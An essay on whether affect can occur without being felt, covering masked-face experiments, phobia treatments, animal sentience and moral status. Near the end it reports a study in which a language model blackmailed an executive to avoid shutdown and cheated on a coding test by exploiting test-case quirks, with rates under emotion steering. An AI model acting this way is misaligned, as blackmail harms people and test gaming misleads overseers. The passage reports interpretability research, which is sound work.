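To avoid the problem that fearful faces look distinctive, Bruchmann, Gespers and colleagues (2026) gave neutral faces a threatening meaning in *Early Responses to Nonconscious Fear‐Conditioned Faces*. Loud screams sometimes followed four of the faces, and mild sounds such as rain sometimes followed four others. The faces paired with screams varied between participants.

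Each face then appeared for 17 milliseconds. A mask of scrambled face parts followed either immediately or after a 200-millisecond gap, which usually left the face visible. After every trial, participants rated what they had seen. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp and focused on the N170, a wave that appears about 170 milliseconds after a face and reflects early processing of the face's structure.

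When the 40 participants reported seeing only the mask, the N170 was the same for both kinds of face. The data were about 5.6 times more probable if the learned threat had no effect than if it had one. An earlier wave, which reflects simpler visual processing, showed no effect either.

The results for seen faces make this finding less decisive. Even when people saw the faces, the N170 did not differ reliably across the whole group. It was larger for the threatening faces only among the 33 people who had come to rate them as more negative, threatening and arousing. That difference was just significant (p = 0.038), and its Bayes factor of 1.4 is very weak evidence. Since the experiment could hardly detect an effect of threatening faces that people saw, it could easily have missed a smaller effect of faces they did not see.

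Bruchmann's team, from the same laboratory, had earlier used the same kind of masking and found that the N170 did differ between unseen fearful and unseen neutral faces. Together, these results may mean that the visual cortex responds to how an unseen face looks but not to what the viewer has learned about it. If so, many experiments with fearful faces may have measured sensitivity to wide eyes and open mouths.

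The N170 comes from the cortex, and Bruchmann and colleagues accept that the amygdala could have responded without affecting it. But the right amygdala may influence the N170. *Rapid processing of fearful faces relies on the right amygdala* (Framorando, Moses and colleagues, 2021) reports that fearful faces increased the N170 in healthy people and in patients who had lost the left amygdala to surgery, but not in those who had lost the right. It was also the right amygdala that responded to masked conditioned faces in 1998, so if it had responded strongly in the new experiment, the N170 might have grown too. This evidence is only suggestive, because the surgery may have damaged more than the amygdala and the faces in the 2021 study were fearful, not conditioned. Bruchmann's team also planned to measure participants' pupils as a sign of bodily arousal, but technical failures ruined the recordings.

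### What amygdala activity can show

Even if the amygdala responds to pictures that people haven't consciously seen, this would not establish that they had an affective reaction, because the amygdala does other things as well. *Dataset of spiking and LFP activity invasively recorded in the human amygdala* (2021) lists novelty detection and face perception among its functions, alongside emotion and learning about unpleasant events.

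Lisa Feldman Barrett thinks novelty explains Whalen's result. In "Amygdala experiments of Paul Whalen", a note on the website for her book *How Emotions Are Made*, she argues that the brain merged the hidden fearful face with the neutral face that followed, and the amygdala responded to the strange combination. When Whalen later used a scrambled face as the mask, the amygdala did not respond. Her explanation works less well for the 1998 experiment with conditioned faces. Both faces were angry, the men had seen them equally often, and the same kind of mask followed each, so one combination should not have been much stranger than the other.

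Relevance is harder to rule out. A face that has preceded a very loud noise is worth noticing, and Pessoa and Adolphs think the amygdala's main role in vision is to help the brain assess how much something matters to the animal. The amygdala could respond in this way before any good-or-bad reaction. To separate the two, experimenters could pair one hidden face with a scream and another with an equally important reward. If the amygdala responded equally to both, its activity, like sweating, would not show whether the reaction was good or bad. A different pattern of activity for each face would be better evidence of affect, especially if people also became more inclined to avoid the face paired with the scream and approach the other.

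Even then, the scan would not show whether the person felt the reaction. LeDoux would expect the amygdala to respond much the same with or without a feeling of fear. The men in the 1998 experiment heard the noise three more times before every scan and may have been uneasy throughout, but nobody recorded how they felt while they waited for the next face.

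## Was the feeling really absent?

The students in the drink studies might have felt a reaction to the hidden faces even if they never saw them. Their mood ratings did not change, but this could have happened for reasons other than a lack of feeling.

### What a flat mood rating can show

In the first drink study, Winkielman and colleagues found almost no correlation between students' moods and how much they poured (r = 0.03). But a study of 39 people has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is about 0.43 or more, which is large for psychology. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.29 to 0.34. The experimenters would have needed about 190 students to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, and about 780 for a correlation of 0.1.

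It is better to measure how far the faces shifted mood than to rely on the correlation, because students arrive in good or bad moods for reasons unrelated to the faces. Very thirsty students rated their mood 0.64 points lower after happy faces than after angry ones (p = 0.35). These figures imply a 95% interval from about 2 points lower to 0.7 points higher. On a scale from −5 to 5, a rise of 0.7 is less than one step, so a student who felt slightly better after the happy faces could easily have chosen the same number.

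Many students probably did choose the same number both times. They had already rated their mood once, after the neutral faces, and the published statistics imply a correlation of about 0.87 between the first and second mood ratings, and about 0.96 for arousal. The scales may have been very reliable, which would make the lack of change more convincing, or students may have remembered their first answer and repeated it.

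The second study measured mood with 20 adjectives, and the overall score was 1.18 after happy faces and 1.14 after angry ones. But the list did not include "happy", "sad", "pleased" or "calm". A student with a mild, pleasant feeling would have had to report it as something like "inspired" or "enthusiastic". Winkielman and Gogolushko later added "happy" and "angry" to the list, but these ratings were among the data they lost from their experiment with hidden faces.

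The drink studies also lacked a comparison with something known to cause a mild feeling. In the 2018 experiment, students who could see the faces rated their mood at 1.67 after happy ones and 1.79 after angry ones. The scale may be too crude to register a reaction to a smile, or eight photographs of smiling strangers may not make anybody feel better, whether or not they see them. Experimenters could distinguish between these possibilities by giving some students a small present and checking whether their ratings rise.

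Winkielman and Gogolushko accept much of this. They write that showing an effect is absent would take a Bayes factor favouring its absence, ideally from much larger samples. They add that using more sensitive measures or testing people who are attuned to their bodies might reveal a feeling.

### Too faint, too brief or misplaced

The simplest alternative to unfelt affect is that the students had a feeling too faint for the scale to detect. No experiment can rule this out, because a feeling could always be too faint for even a better scale. But the explanation becomes less plausible as measurements improve, since at some point the supposed feeling would be too faint to explain anything.

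The feeling may also have gone by the time anyone asked about it. Each hidden smile might have caused a second of pleasure while the student was busy judging the sex of the next face. Students could then truthfully report no change when asked how they felt "right now". But some of them rated their mood before they received the drink, so if the feeling had already gone, whatever changed their drinking must have outlasted it. Experimenters could ask about feelings after every face, but the questions might disrupt the effect, as visibility ratings seem to have done in some priming experiments.

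Lisa Feldman Barrett thinks the students did feel something. In *Affective realism*, a note to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, she calls "unconscious affect" a misnomer, because people in these studies are unaware only of where the affect came from and how it influences them. By affective realism she means the tendency to experience one's own affect as a fact about the world. For example, a friend who slept badly may snap at you as though you were the problem. Murphy and Zajonc had similarly suggested that affect from an unseen source is diffuse, and that people cannot tell where it came from or what it is about.

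But not knowing the source of a feeling doesn't explain the flat mood ratings. The experimenters asked students how pleasant they felt, not why, and someone can report being irritable without knowing the cause. Barrett's account therefore works only if the students experienced the pleasantness as a quality of the drink. That is close to Winkielman's own later suggestion, and it is just as hard to reconcile with the unchanged ratings of deliciousness. It is also hard to reconcile with the results from students who rated their mood first, because they had not yet received the drink. The neutral faces on the screen may have seemed a little friendlier to them, but the experimenters didn't ask them about the faces.

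### Unseen stimuli that did change mood

Hidden stimuli can change how people say they feel. In *Subliminal Mere Exposure*, Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc (2000) showed 74 students Chinese characters for 5 milliseconds each, each followed by a one-second mask of dots. One group saw 25 different characters, and the other saw five characters five times each. On a scale from 1 (sad) to 5 (happy), the group that saw repeated characters averaged 3.67 and the other group 3.21. The repeated-character group also chose faces with bigger smiles from a row of drawings to represent their mood. A third scale, from depressed to upbeat, showed a similar difference that was not quite significant. Hicks and King (2010) also found that repeated hidden stimuli improved reported mood.

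In a second experiment with 205 students, Monahan and colleagues found that seeing shapes repeatedly made people like other things more, even shapes of a different kind. They suggest that repetition makes people less alert and less tense, and that the resulting good mood makes them like whatever they see next more.

Monahan and colleagues did not test whether their students could see the characters. This matters less than it would with faces, because glimpsing an unfamiliar character doesn't suggest to someone that they ought to feel happy, the way glimpsing a smile might.

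Monahan and colleagues' result gives Winkielman some support, since it shows that a simple mood scale can detect the effect of unseen stimuli. The difference they found on the happy–sad scale was about 0.56 standard deviations. The first drink study could not rule out an effect of 0.7 points. Ratings on the −5 to 5 scale had a standard deviation of about 1.9 in the 2018 drink experiment, so 0.7 points is a little under 0.4 standard deviations. If this comparison is fair, the first drink study would probably have detected a change in mood as large as the one Monahan and colleagues found, but it could easily have missed one half that size.

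Differences in procedure might explain why mood changed in one experiment and not the other. Monahan's students saw 25 characters instead of eight faces, only had to watch the screen, and rated their mood once, so they had no earlier answer to repeat. All of this would make a feeling easier to notice or report. But repetition may also relax people gradually, whereas a smile may cause only a momentary reaction. An experiment could test this by showing people 25 hidden smiles or 25 hidden frowns and asking about their mood once.

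The strength of the reaction probably matters too, since Öhman's fearful participants reported unease after masked pictures of the animal they feared. *Systematic Review of Studies on Subliminal Exposure to Phobic Stimuli* (Frumento, Menicucci and colleagues, 2021) describes a related experiment in which 18 women with spider phobia found a sudden loud noise more unpleasant after masked pictures of spiders. Barrett would expect this kind of result, because the change appeared in how the noise seemed to them.

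Patients with blindsight could provide a better test, because researchers can leave a picture in the blind part of their visual field for much longer than a mask allows. *Nonconscious Emotional Activation Colors First Impressions* (Lapate, Rokers and colleagues, 2013) cites evidence from Tamietto and others that such patients have stronger bodily reactions to emotional pictures they cannot see. *Right Hemisphere Dominance for Unconscious Emotionally Salient Stimuli* reports faster responses to visible faces. Neither finding shows whether the patients felt anything. A fearful face that stays in the blind field for several seconds might give a feeling time to build, and researchers could then ask patients about the feeling while it lasted.

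### Does a large effect require a large feeling?

Very thirsty students drank an estimated 34 millilitres more after happy faces than after angry ones, a little over two tablespoons. Winkielman and colleagues think the change in drinking was too large for a faint feeling to explain, but it was large only as a percentage, and a very slight feeling might be enough to produce it.

Their own theory also weakens the argument. If thirst amplifies the effect of the faces, we can't infer from how much someone drinks how strongly they reacted to the faces.

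Lapate and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They showed students fearful faces, spiders and flowers for about a second each. In some blocks the students could see the pictures, and in others flashing patterns shown to the other eye hid them. After half of the pictures, the students saw a stranger with a neutral expression and rated how much they liked this person. The researchers excluded 15 of the 67 students for identifying hidden pictures better than chance and another six for having too few measurable skin responses.

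Fearful faces made students sweat more than flowers did, whether or not the students saw them. When the fearful faces were hidden, students who sweated more in response to them also tended to like the strangers less (a correlation of −0.38). When the faces were visible, there was no such relationship (0.09). Lapate and colleagues conclude that awareness of an emotional picture can stop the bodily reaction to it from affecting judgements of unrelated people.

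If so, a small reaction whose source a person can't identify may affect behaviour more than a larger one whose source they know. A large effect on drinking would then be poor evidence of a strong feeling.

The result needs repeating, however. The confidence interval for the difference between the two correlations only just excludes zero. Removing people who scored significantly above chance leaves in others who could partly see the pictures. The result also conflicts with Hedger, Adams and Garner's experiment with flashing patterns, in which unseen threats did not increase sweating.

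Reported mood did not change in this experiment either, and Lapate and colleagues take this to mean that affect can influence judgements without being felt. But students rated their mood only once per block, on a four-point scale cruder than the one used in the drink studies. The correlation also fits Schwarz and Clore's feelings-as-information model, in which people do feel something and mistake it for a reaction to the stranger.

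Bodily reactions are a poor guide to feelings even when people can see the pictures. *Multivoxel pattern analysis reveals dissociations between subjective fear and its physiological correlates* gives a correlation of 0.43 between 30 people's fear ratings and their skin conductance, so each accounted for only 19% of the variation in the other. People reported some fear on 59% of trials, but their skin conductance rose appreciably on only 28%, so they reported fear without much sweating on at least 31% of trials.

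### Approaching a tarantula

Some treatments for phobias use unseen pictures, and their results may show whether fearful behaviour can change while the feeling stays the same. Siegel, Anderson and Han (2011), in *Very brief exposure II*, first asked 36 students with a strong fear of spiders and 35 without it to approach a live tarantula in a tank. On a scale from 0 to 10, students scored 1 for entering the room, 6 for taking off the lid and putting it back, 9 for putting a hand in the tank, and 10 for agreeing to touch the spider, though the experimenters never let anyone do it.

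A week later, the students saw 24 masked pictures of either spiders or flowers, for about 25 milliseconds each, and then approached the tarantula again. They rated their distress from 0 to 10 just before and after the pictures. The table gives the averages for the students who feared spiders.

| Masked pictures | Approach score, before | Approach score, after | Distress, before | Distress, after |
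|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiders | 6.9 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Flowers | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Students who had seen the masked spiders went closer to the tarantula than before, while distress rose by the same amount in both groups. Siegel and colleagues interpret this to mean that behaviour can change separately from conscious experience.

But the students rated their distress around the computer task, not while they stood at the tank. The ratings therefore suggest that the masked spiders were no more upsetting to look at than the masked flowers. They don't rule out that students went closer to the tarantula because they felt less afraid of it. The improvement was also only about half a step on the scale, which Siegel and colleagues say is too small to matter clinically.

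Frumento and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of hidden phobic stimuli and concluded that such exposure reduces avoidance but "hardly improves subjective fear". They describe two exceptions by Siegel's group, in which both avoidance and reported fear fell in people who had already had some exposure they could see. Their summary isn't always reliable on this point, since they list the ratings in Öhman and Soares's study as unaffected, although Öhman and Soares reported that fearful participants felt worse. *Scientific American*'s "New 'Unconscious' Therapies Could Help Treat Phobias" describes another apparent exception, from 1978. Researchers showed people with agoraphobia a heavily dimmed film of crowded markets and public transport. The patients said they saw nothing, but their symptoms improved afterwards, including symptoms they reported themselves, according to Siegel and colleagues.

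Reports of this research sometimes equate approaching a spider with feeling less afraid. *Unconscious Exposure to a Feared Stimulus Can Reduce Fear, Study Shows*, from the Brain & Behavior Research Foundation, describes a later experiment in which women with spider phobia moved closer to a tarantula after being shown masked pictures, and adds that their fear was reduced. They may well have felt less afraid, but moving closer doesn't establish that.

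In 2024, Paul Siegel and Bradley Peterson reviewed this kind of treatment. According to the British Psychological Society, they do not think the conscious and unconscious systems involved in learning fear are completely independent. They expect the best treatment to start with hidden pictures, which might make it easier for patients to face ordinary exposure therapy and deal with the fear they feel.

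### Rewarding brain activity

A treatment that uses brain scans separates bodily responses from reported fear more clearly. In *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears*, Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues (2018) worked with 17 people who were afraid of certain animals. They used scans of people who did not fear one of these animals to train a computer program to recognise the brain activity associated with it. Fearful participants earned money whenever their own brain activity resembled this pattern. The payments were meant to link the brain's representation of the animal with something good, without the person having to think about the animal.

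Afterwards, pictures of that animal caused less sweating and a weaker amygdala response. Responses to a second feared animal, which the training had not targeted, did not fall in the same way. But participants reported as much fear as before. Unlike the tarantula experiment, this study compared the body's response with feelings about the same pictures.

This result is a problem for James, because on his view a weaker bodily response should bring weaker fear, unless other bodily changes made up the difference. It fits LeDoux's theory much better. But the participants still felt afraid, so it is not a case of unfelt affect. If anything, it shows that a feeling can persist when the measured bodily response shrinks.

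The claim that reported fear did not change has the same weakness as the flat mood ratings. With 17 people, a study of this kind has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.7 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so it could have missed a modest reduction in fear.

Cushing, Lau and colleagues tested the method on people with at least two diagnosed animal phobias in *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias* (2024). Participants lay in the scanner and tried to make a green disc grow, without knowing that its size depended on how closely their brain activity matched the pattern for one of the animals. They tried thinking about their families, doing mental arithmetic and focusing on their breath. None reported thinking about either animal.

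Cushing and colleagues had planned to test 30 people, but the pandemic left them with 18 for the main analysis. The amygdala's response to the trained animal fell, while its response to the other animal did not. They had predicted that fear ratings would stay the same, but 18 people are too few to establish that, even if the ratings appear unchanged. Tundra Space lists a further trial that is planned to include 60 people and finish on 30 September 2026. The larger sample could give a more precise estimate of any change in reported fear.

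Evidence of unfelt affect would need the opposite result, a reaction that persists after the feeling has gone. One experiment in Frumento and colleagues' review comes closer. Lipka and others scanned 14 women with spider phobia before and after cognitive behavioural therapy. After therapy, the amygdala responded less to visible spiders, and the women whose responses fell most also reported the greatest improvement. The brain's response to masked spiders did not change.

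These women felt better, but their amygdala still responded to pictures of spiders they could not see. We can't conclude that they had fear they didn't feel, because an amygdala response isn't enough to show fear, and their reported improvement doesn't show how they felt when the masked pictures appeared. A more convincing test would be to show successfully treated patients a series of masked spiders, ask them immediately afterwards how they felt, and check whether they still sweated, startled more easily or moved away.

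## What the findings imply for animals, infants and machines

Nobody can ask a crab or a newborn baby to rate its mood from −5 to 5. Researchers have to judge from behaviour and bodily responses, and the experiments with hidden faces and low doses of morphine are a reason to doubt that these are enough. The argument goes like this:

1. People sometimes sweat, approach something, avoid it or value it differently while reporting no feeling.
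2. If their reports are accurate, whatever produces these responses can work without feeling.
3. The same could be true of a creature that cannot report anything.
4. So approach, avoidance, arousal and changed valuation do not by themselves show that the creature feels.

*My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear* (Kret, Massen and de Waal, 2022) holds that emotions can exist without feelings in both animals and people. This does not imply that animals feel nothing, and it leaves open how often their emotions come with feelings.

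The first step depends on contested experiments, but the conclusion has other support. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, Mason and Lavery (2022) collected responses from subjects they assume are not conscious of what they are responding to: plants, single-celled organisms, spinal cords disconnected from the brain, mammals and birds without the front part of the brain, and people who are asleep, anaesthetised or unaware of a stimulus. A rat's disconnected spinal cord can learn to hold up a leg to avoid shocks. Rats with nothing left above the midbrain take in more sugar solution after going without food, and they lick or bite where an experimenter hurts them. Even a mimosa plant reacts less to a lit match after its leaves are sprayed with a local anaesthetic. Mason and Lavery conclude that a sceptic could accept all of these responses in a fish and still think it "no more sentient than a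 potato". They treat fish as sentient, as a precaution.

### How much a sign is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 kinds of creature feel and 100 don't. Some sign of affect, such as learning to avoid a place where something bad happened, appears in 90 of the kinds that feel and 60 of those that don't. If we pick at random a kind that shows the sign, the chance that it feels is 90 out of 150, or 60%, compared with 50% if we didn't know about the sign.

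In this example, the absence of the sign would be more informative. Of the 50 kinds of creature without it, only 10 feel, so a creature that lacks the sign has a 20% chance of feeling.

Additional signs may add little evidence of feeling, because approach, arousal and changed valuation could all come from a single affective reaction, felt or unfelt. A creature that shows one of them would then probably show the others too. If a second sign were instead independent of the first and equally common, a creature with both would have a 69% chance of feeling.

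The important number is the 60 unfeeling kinds that show the sign. If only 10 did, finding the sign would raise the chance of feeling to 90%. Experiments on people help us estimate this number mainly for the subtler signs. We already know, without the drink studies, that a spinal cord can withdraw a leg. But if unfelt affect can also change how much someone will pay for a drink, we should expect some creatures that feel nothing to value things in fairly sophisticated ways.

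In *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, a review that Winkielman co-wrote, Paul, Sher and colleagues (2020) apply this point to two kinds of animal experiment. In one, hermit crabs that normally prefer a large shell settled for a smaller one when the large shell gave them shocks above a certain voltage. In the other, researchers give an animal an ambiguous cue, between one that predicts a reward and one that predicts something unpleasant. Animals that have had bad experiences tend to respond as if the unpleasant thing were coming, and even honeybees do this. Paul and colleagues cite the drink studies as a reason to think affect can influence decisions without being felt. They suggest finding out whether people need conscious feelings to make such trade-offs before drawing conclusions about crabs.

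Affect is worth studying in animals even if nobody knows whether they feel it. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* (Paul and Mendl, 2025) defines an affective state as one that rewards and punishers bring about, and a reward as anything an animal will work for. Researchers can measure what a rat or a bee will work for, but Paul and Mendl admit that there is currently "no reliable access" to what the animal feels.

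When I invented my numbers, I also assumed that every creature either feels or doesn't. The blog post *4. The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020) points out that animal minds resemble ours in some respects and not in others, and argues that it makes no sense to call their mental states conscious to some degree. If so, we can't describe an animal whose mind only partly resembles ours, such as a bee, as slightly conscious.

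### Are unaware people a good guide?

The effects of masked stimuli on people are brief and weak, so someone who thinks animals have feelings can reasonably object that we can't learn much from them about an animal that guards a wound for days. Nobody has shown that people can have a strong, lasting affective state without feeling it.

The rats without a forebrain give this objection some support. Mason and Lavery quote a description of them carrying on grooming as soon as the painful stimulus stops, "as if nothing had happened". Intact rats keep licking the injury, stay still and avoid the experimenter. A lasting reaction might therefore be a better sign of feeling than the first one. But removing most of a rat's brain also removes much of what it needs to remember the injury, so the difference may have nothing to do with feeling.

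Another objection is that the students were conscious the whole time, even if one reaction was not, and a system that had never been conscious might not develop such reactions. The students had spent their lives consciously learning what a smile means. The morphine users had felt the drug at higher doses. In most of the experiments in which hidden pictures of money made people work harder, the experimenters had already explained the task, and Mason and Lavery say it is unknown whether anyone could have learned it from hidden rewards alone. They accept that this objection may apply to their own use of unaware humans.

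Electrical stimulation studies have the same problem. Paul and colleagues describe one in which precise stimulation of the amygdala raised patients' heart rate and made them sweat without changing what they experienced, though similar stimulation caused fear in other patients. The patients were awake and could say what they felt, so this is good evidence that a bodily response can occur without a feeling, but it still comes from conscious brains.

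The human evidence for unconscious emotion comes from conscious brains. The experiments on rats and spinal cords are less open to this objection, but they provide no reports that feeling is absent, so interpreting them depends on an assumption about which brains are conscious. Anyone who agrees with Panksepp or Merker that the brainstem can support feeling will doubt that a rat with a working midbrain feels nothing.

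### Looking for abilities that need awareness

A better sign of awareness would be something people can do only, or much more easily, when they are aware of the stimulus. In *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (2020), the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes looking for such abilities in animals. He assumes only that conscious perception facilitates a cluster of abilities, and does not commit to a theory of what consciousness is.

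His first example is trace conditioning, in which a person learns that one event predicts another after a gap, such as a tone followed a second later by a puff of air to the eye. In experiments by Robert Clark and Larry Squire, people who were too distracted to notice the connection did not learn to blink at the tone, but they could still learn when the tone and the puff overlapped. Another example is adapting quickly when a rule reverses. In a study by Eoin Travers and others, arrowheads predicted where a target would appear, and then the rule was reversed. People who could see the arrowheads adjusted within 100 trials, while those shown masked arrowheads did not.

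Birch doesn't think any one ability is enough to show that an animal is conscious of a stimulus, since it might do unconsciously what people do consciously. He wants researchers to look for several abilities in the same species and then try masking the stimuli. If the mask stopped all the abilities at once but left simpler kinds of learning intact, as it should in people, this would be evidence both that the animal had been conscious of the unmasked stimulus and that the mask had removed that awareness.

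Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, describes a similar experiment on rhesus monkeys by Moshe Shay Ben-Haim and colleagues. A square appeared on one side of a screen just before a target appeared on the other. When the square lasted 400 milliseconds, the monkeys learned to look the opposite way and found the target faster. When it lasted 17 milliseconds, about as long as the hidden faces in the first drink study, it drew their attention to the wrong side and slowed them down. People showed the same pattern, and they reported seeing the 400-millisecond square but not the 17-millisecond one.

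Gutfreund thinks the reasoning is circular, because it assumes that an animal that responds like a human also has feelings like a human's, which was the question. He is right that the experiment can't prove this. But if a response depends on awareness in every person tested, finding it in a closely related species is better evidence of awareness than finding a response that a spinal cord can produce. Gutfreund's objection would rule out any test based on behaviour, and Birch replies that such critics are also rejecting the scientific study of consciousness in humans.

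The tests have more specific problems. Trace conditioning may not need awareness after all:

- *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* cites reports of it in sleep and under anaesthesia.
- *Fishnition* cites evidence of it with masked cues and in patients in a vegetative state.
- Mason and Lavery add guinea pigs without a forebrain.

Honeybees can do it too, which *Animal sentience*, a 2022 review, considers weak evidence of feeling when taken alone.

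The dispute over Öhman's work also affects whether trace conditioning can serve as a test of awareness. In the experiment by Esteves and colleagues, a gap separated the masked angry face from the shock. If people really learned the connection without seeing the face, then learning across a gap does not require awareness. The weaknesses that Mertens and Engelhard found in this kind of research therefore count against Öhman's conclusions but make the test easier to defend.

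Even a perfect test of this kind might show only that an animal consciously *sees*. Mason and Lavery point out that people can lose sight, smell or pain separately, so evidence of conscious vision is little or no evidence of felt pain. They suggest testing abilities that involve affect more directly, including the ability to report one's own state. For most of these abilities, researchers would first have to show that people can't do the same thing with an unfelt reaction, and the drink studies show how difficult that is.

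### Newborn babies

A newborn's smile at sugar is also a weak sign of feeling, but most of us start above 50% with babies. They have human brains, though immature ones, and they grow into people who say that they feel things. If we begin 90% confident that newborns feel, a sign as strong as the one in my example raises that to 93%, so nearly all the confidence comes from what we already knew about babies.

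Theories of consciousness don't settle the matter. Birch notes that the evidence for the global workspace theory, on which a state becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, comes from adults who can report what they experience. So we can't use the theory to determine how much of the adult system a baby could lack and still be conscious. A baby who failed a test such as rapid reversal learning might just be a slow learner, so failing wouldn't show that the baby felt nothing.

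### Emotion concepts in language models

Unlike babies and crabs, the language models behind chatbots readily answer questions about their feelings. They learn by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of mostly human writing. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotion inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

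The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, without using the word itself. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. They averaged the activations for the stories about, say, desperation, and subtracted the average for all the emotions to get a "vector", a pattern of numbers that stands for desperation in the model. They could then measure how strongly the pattern appeared as the model processed other text, or "steer" the model by adding the pattern to its activations or subtracting it from them.

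In one test, the model played an assistant reading a company's emails. It learned from the emails that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. In another, the model had to write code to sum a list of numbers faster than was realistically possible, and could pass only by exploiting a quirk of the test cases. The table gives the results of steering at a strength of 0.05, or 5% of the usual size of the activations.

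| Steering | Blackmailed the executive | Cheated on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Without steering, the model cheated on the coding task 30% of the time. Steering had far larger effects than anyone has produced with a masked face. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both made blackmail less common, so the effects don't depend simply on whether an emotion is positive or negative.

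In another experiment, closer to the drink studies, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, and steered it while it processed the words for some of them. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's score by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. Under the standard formula, the model would choose an activity with a lead that size about 77% of the time. Steering with "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points.

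Other researchers have found similar patterns. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that they are consistent across datasets and languages, and that steering works even in Hindi, where it worked least well. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know which text was which agreed that steering between joy and anger changed the tone as intended, although the angry text was mostly garbled profanity. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked in all nine models tested. The smallest was GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. If a model this simple has emotion-like representations, then such representations are a poor sign of feeling, unless we accept that GPT-2 feels too.

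To count as unfelt affect under Winkielman's definition, the representations must have valenced causes and valenced effects on behaviour, and the experiment on preferences comes close to showing both. But the question about the drink studies applies here too: whether the hidden smile caused a reaction or only brought an idea to mind. Sofroniew and colleagues took their vectors from stories about fictional characters, and the same vectors respond to the emotions of the user, a character in a novel or the assistant. Adding the "blissful" vector to an activity may simply make the model process it as a blissful activity. The patterns also follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who gets terrible news stays sad for a while. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that it may be wrong to expect persistence from this kind of system, which can draw on earlier text instead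 of maintaining a state.

The researchers call what they found "functional emotions" and say that it does not imply any subjective experience. They also say that the difference may not matter for understanding how the model behaves. That seems right if the aim is to prevent blackmail, but it does not settle whether the model feels anything.

### Why not just ask the model?

The masking experiments usually rely on people's own reports to determine whether they felt something. These reports have many faults, but we have good reason to think that people who say they feel pleasant usually do. A language model has learned from billions of sentences how people talk about their feelings, so it can produce a convincing report whether or not it has feelings. If models with and without feelings would be equally likely to say "I feel uneasy", the statement is no evidence of whether a model has feelings.

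Training can also change a model's answers about its feelings. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model about Anthropic possibly withdrawing it, the version without its final training wrote that it had no personal desires or fears about its existence. The finished version wrote that, if it had something like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". The final training might have changed what the model feels, or only the character it plays. Models can describe themselves falsely, as when an earlier Claude model claimed to be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

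A model's calm answer is no more trustworthy than an anxious one. Steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat on the coding task without any visible sign of desperation in its writing. This closely resembles the drink studies, but the students' flat ratings count as evidence of unfelt affect only because we expect people to mention a feeling if they have one, and we have no such expectation of a model. Sofroniew and colleagues add that training a model not to express negative emotions might teach it to conceal them, which would make its reports even less useful.

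### Does an unfelt bad state matter?

Most philosophers would say that if a model or a crab feels nothing, we can't harm it in any way that matters for its own sake. Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, distinguishes the view that only beings with pleasant or unpleasant experiences matter morally from the view that any conscious experience is enough. Few people think a being can matter morally without being conscious.

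*Consciousness Makes Things Matter* (Lee, 2025) discusses the "phenomenal theory", which ties having a welfare to having experiences. A thermostat has a target temperature, but a cold room isn't bad for it, and the natural explanation is that a thermostat has no experiences. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers agrees that only beings capable of consciousness matter for their own sake, but denies that they must be capable of pleasure or suffering. On his view, a being that could see and think consciously but never felt good or bad would still matter.

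These claims concern which beings matter morally. The thirsty students were certainly conscious, so they mattered, but we can still ask whether an unfelt reaction to a masked frown was bad for them. It is hard to see how it could have been, since most people with toothache would welcome a pill that removed the feeling of pain, even if they still avoided chewing on the bad tooth.

Peter Carruthers takes the opposite view, arguing in *Suffering without Subjectivity* that suffering can occur without any conscious experience. According to Paul and colleagues, he thinks that most animals probably lack conscious experience, so on the usual view their pain would not matter. Carruthers argues that such animals could still deserve sympathy. Ordinary suffering feels bad and also involves a frustrated desire, usually for it to stop. In *Sympathy and subjectivity*, he asks which of the two we should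 sympathise with. If it is the frustrated desire, an animal could deserve sympathy without feeling anything.

This view has some plausibility. If a woman wants her children to do well after her death and they don't, many people think this goes against her interests, although she will never feel the disappointment. But she was conscious when she formed the desire, and it is much less clear that a desire matters if nobody has ever consciously had it. The morphine users are also a difficult case for this view. They worked for a dose they could not feel, but it would be odd to say that we wronged them by withholding it if they neither noticed the difference nor cared.

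In *Consciousness Ain't All That*, Levy (2024) thinks that many arguments for the importance of consciousness are circular. He also says that they can't explain why some conscious beings seem to matter more than others, and suggests that how a mind works is what counts. The second objection shows at most that consciousness isn't the only thing that matters. A pig and a person may both be conscious and differ in moral status for some other reason, but that wouldn't show that an unconscious being could matter at all.

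The answer also depends on what valence is. Carruthers (2018), in *Valence and Value*, says there are two serious accounts. On one, valence is an intrinsic quality of an experience, part of what the experience is like. Unfelt valence would then be impossible, and the students either felt something or had no affective reaction. On the other, valence represents something as good or bad, without needing concepts to do so. The brain could presumably do that unconsciously, just as it can represent a face that the person doesn't see. But representing something as bad need not be bad for anyone.

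On Chalmers's view, the moral status of language models depends on whether they are conscious, and the emotion vectors provide little evidence about that. On Carruthers's view, frustrated desires could matter morally even if a system doesn't feel them, but an active emotion vector doesn't by itself show that a model has such desires. The "desperate" vector also becomes active when the model writes a story about a desperate man, where there is no reason to think that anyone's desires have been frustrated.
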